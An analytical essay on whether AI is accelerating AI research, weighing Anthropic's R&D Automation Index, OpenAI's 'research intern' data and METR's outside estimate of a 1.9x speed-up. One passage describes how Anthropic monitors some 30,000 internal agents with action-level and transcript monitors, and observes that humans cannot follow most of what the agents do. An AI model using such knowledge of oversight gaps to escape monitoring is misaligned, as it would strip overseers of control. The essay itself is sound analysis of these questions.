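The three models agreed closely on which pull requests were larger, but on the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the estimates are double the true figure, a "24-hour" day contains 12 hours of work, which a determined engineer could do without AI. The method would also credit a week's work to one day if someone committed it all on Friday. Errors like these affect the percentages more than the trend, as long as people's habits stay the same.

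Epoch AI treats the hours as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built things differently. Anyone can repeat the analysis, which is a clear advantage over Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal figures.

### How much of the work does Claude lead?

In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which covers all of AI R&D, not only code. It rates work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works fully autonomously). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

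According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, a news report on Anthropic's post, the share of work that Claude led (AL4) rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher and none was at AL5, so Claude collaborated (AL3) on at least another 64%.

"Leads" means less here than in most workplaces, where the person who leads a project usually has a say in its purpose. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI at AL5 would also identify the problem, decide what work it required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without a person. If the shop's engineer tells an agent to get the slow page under a second and then approves its fix, that would probably count as AL4. Companies expect roughly the same of a mid-level engineer, who receives a goal and finds the method.

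The rise may look more sudden than the improvement behind it. Suppose raters say that Claude leads if it does at least 90% of a task. If it did 85% of most tasks in February and 95% in August, the share of work it led would go from almost nothing to almost everything. Anthropic's figure rose much less than that, but a threshold like this could explain part of the rise.

The meaning of the 26% also depends on how Anthropic weights the tasks. Suppose Claude leads four tasks that would each take a person two hours, while people lead six that take 12 hours each. Claude then leads 40% of the tasks but only 10% of the hours. If the 26% refers to hours, and Claude's tasks took no human time while everything else took as long as before, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35. Claude's help on work where it only collaborates would raise that figure.

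Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and documents, and used its own models to rate the tasks. Those models may miss the same flaws as the models that did the work. The records also probably cover what an agent produced more fully than the conversation in which two researchers decided what to ask it for, which would make the human part look smaller. Having outsiders rate a random sample of the same tasks would show how large these errors are.

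It is also unclear how closely people supervise the agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 go to people. Both systems look for dangerous behaviour, not poor engineering. The researchers who start the agents presumably check the results, but with so many agents running, nobody can follow most of what they do.

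### What did OpenAI's "research intern" have to do?

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does clearly specified research under human direction and can handle some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition sets no minimum success rate and includes no comparison with human interns, so a system that completed such tasks only occasionally might still qualify.

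OpenAI's measurements come from its researchers' sessions with coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded and how long each task would have taken a person. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, and those tasks may have been harder for the agents.

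OpenAI adds that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, and a job of several days is much longer than eight hours. Needing that much help may not make an agent worse than a human intern, because interns also ask for help often and an intervention may be a single sentence. To make the comparison fair, OpenAI could count how often supervisors step in when human interns do the same tasks.

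The post's most quoted figure is 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in OpenAI's research organisation in mid-August. OpenAI calculates agent-workdays by adding up the time agents spend running and dividing by eight hours. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An hour counts the same whether or not the agent solved the problem. But agents that succeed are usually faster than people, so they may get more done in an hour than a researcher would.

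Spending rose quickly too. By mid-August, the median member of the research organisation was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Staff also ran more experiments per person than at any time since January 2025, when OpenAI began counting. But the company had much more computing power by then, so AI can't account for the whole increase in experiments.

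I find a smaller observation more convincing because it doesn't depend on anyone estimating hours. Researchers at OpenAI used to ask other teams for technical help in an internal channel or at weekly drop-in sessions. Posts in the channel fell during 2026, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. Attendance at the drop-in sessions also fell, and one team stopped holding them. AI evidently took over some of the technical help that engineers used to give each other.

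High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced. That fits the evidence that models are weak at choosing goals. But planning takes far fewer words than programming, so its share would be small even if agents made many of the decisions.

The futurist Ramez Naam concludes from OpenAI's data that AI can still automate only short chunks of the research process, according to a summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* on Noahpinion, the blog that published his essay. The frequent interventions support his reading. But the same data are compatible with a large speed-up, because a researcher whose day consists of many short chunks can still save a lot of time.

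In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself. His main claim is that this feedback would have to be roughly 5–10 times stronger, by his calculation, to keep itself going. Engineers could become several times faster without meeting that condition. Naam also saw no sign in September that AI progress was speeding up, but there is now evidence that it is.

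### Are the models improving faster?

If AI does more of the work of building AI, models should eventually improve faster. Anthropic looks for this with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. It compares how quickly the scores of its best models rose before and after a chosen date:

slope ratio = points gained per month after the date / points gained per month before it

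When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the analysis. With so few models after the break, small choices in the analysis can change the ratio a lot. Suppose models used to gain one point a month, and the only model since the break scores six points above where the trend stood at the break, three months earlier. That is a gain of two points a month, so the ratio is 2. If we assume the break came a month later, one of those six points belongs to the old trend. The other five were gained in two months, so the ratio is 2.5.

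Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than to AI, and it had found that claims that the model had made major discoveries were overstated. The agents available to the people who built Mythos Preview were also weaker than Mythos Preview itself.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI made the key discoveries, but they don't rule out that it sped up the research. If agents halve the time researchers spend repairing failed experiments, the researchers can test more ideas, and every successful idea will still have a human author. Asking who made each discovery would miss this contribution. Outsiders also couldn't check Anthropic's account, because the details of its research are confidential.

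Anthropic's estimates later rose. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi cites a speed-up of at least 1.5x from the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7x from the card for Haiku 5.5.

In November, METR, an outside organisation, published its own estimate after its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and seeing internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main result, that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain this. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably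 contributed to the change in late 2025.

If we take both numbers literally, the pace rose by 0.9 times the old rate, and AI accounts for 0.72 of that 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic's models would still have improved about 1.18 times as fast as before.

### How solid is the estimate?

METR thinks the true figure could well be nearer 1.3x or 3x. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1x to 2.9x, and that the figure falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the lower number may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

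The benchmarks mostly contain tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement in models' general ability. METR also acknowledges, in Infobae's Spanish-language news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, later progress would look like an acceleration by comparison.

METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7x in the Haiku 5.5 card because it includes newer, unreleased models. As thezvi notes, someone who looks only at public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that the pace has otherwise stayed the same. That may explain why Naam saw no acceleration. The unreleased models make his position harder to defend, but outsiders can't test them.

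Outsiders can't see much of the other evidence either. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised an analysis by Anthropic within weeks.

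The secrecy is a serious weakness, but I still give METR's estimate considerable weight. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but didn't pay it, and thezvi writes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. I trust the 80% attributed to AI less, because METR could compare the growth of computing power with the historical trend but not with a version of Anthropic that worked without AI.

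Employees' estimates don't help much. In informal Slack polls, staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, which METR considered very weak evidence. If they really were 12 times as productive, AI progress would be about 2.9 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, or about 1.6 times as fast using the exponent implied by Anthropic's April estimate. METR's figure of 1.9 times lies between the two, so it doesn't settle the dispute between Greenblatt and Anthropic, especially since nobody knows how much the staff overestimated.

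METR's interviews are more useful than the polls for comparing AI with engineers. Staff told METR that AI contributed to research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. The company could therefore approach a doubling of its pace while its models still worked mostly as assistants.

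### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic now says it has crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, although not because of any model it has released. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold in the July 2026 version of the company's policy. To meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and automation must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, personally thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by early November.

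In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, however, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The next day, in a filing for its stock-market listing, the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models.

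The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on what it expects. Anthropic has good reason to do so, since the index can confirm an acceleration only after a delay. A better research assistant first has to speed up work on the next model, which Anthropic then has to train and test before the gain appears in the scores.

The models Anthropic had in July may be an example. The company's August Risk Report treated them as below the threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.
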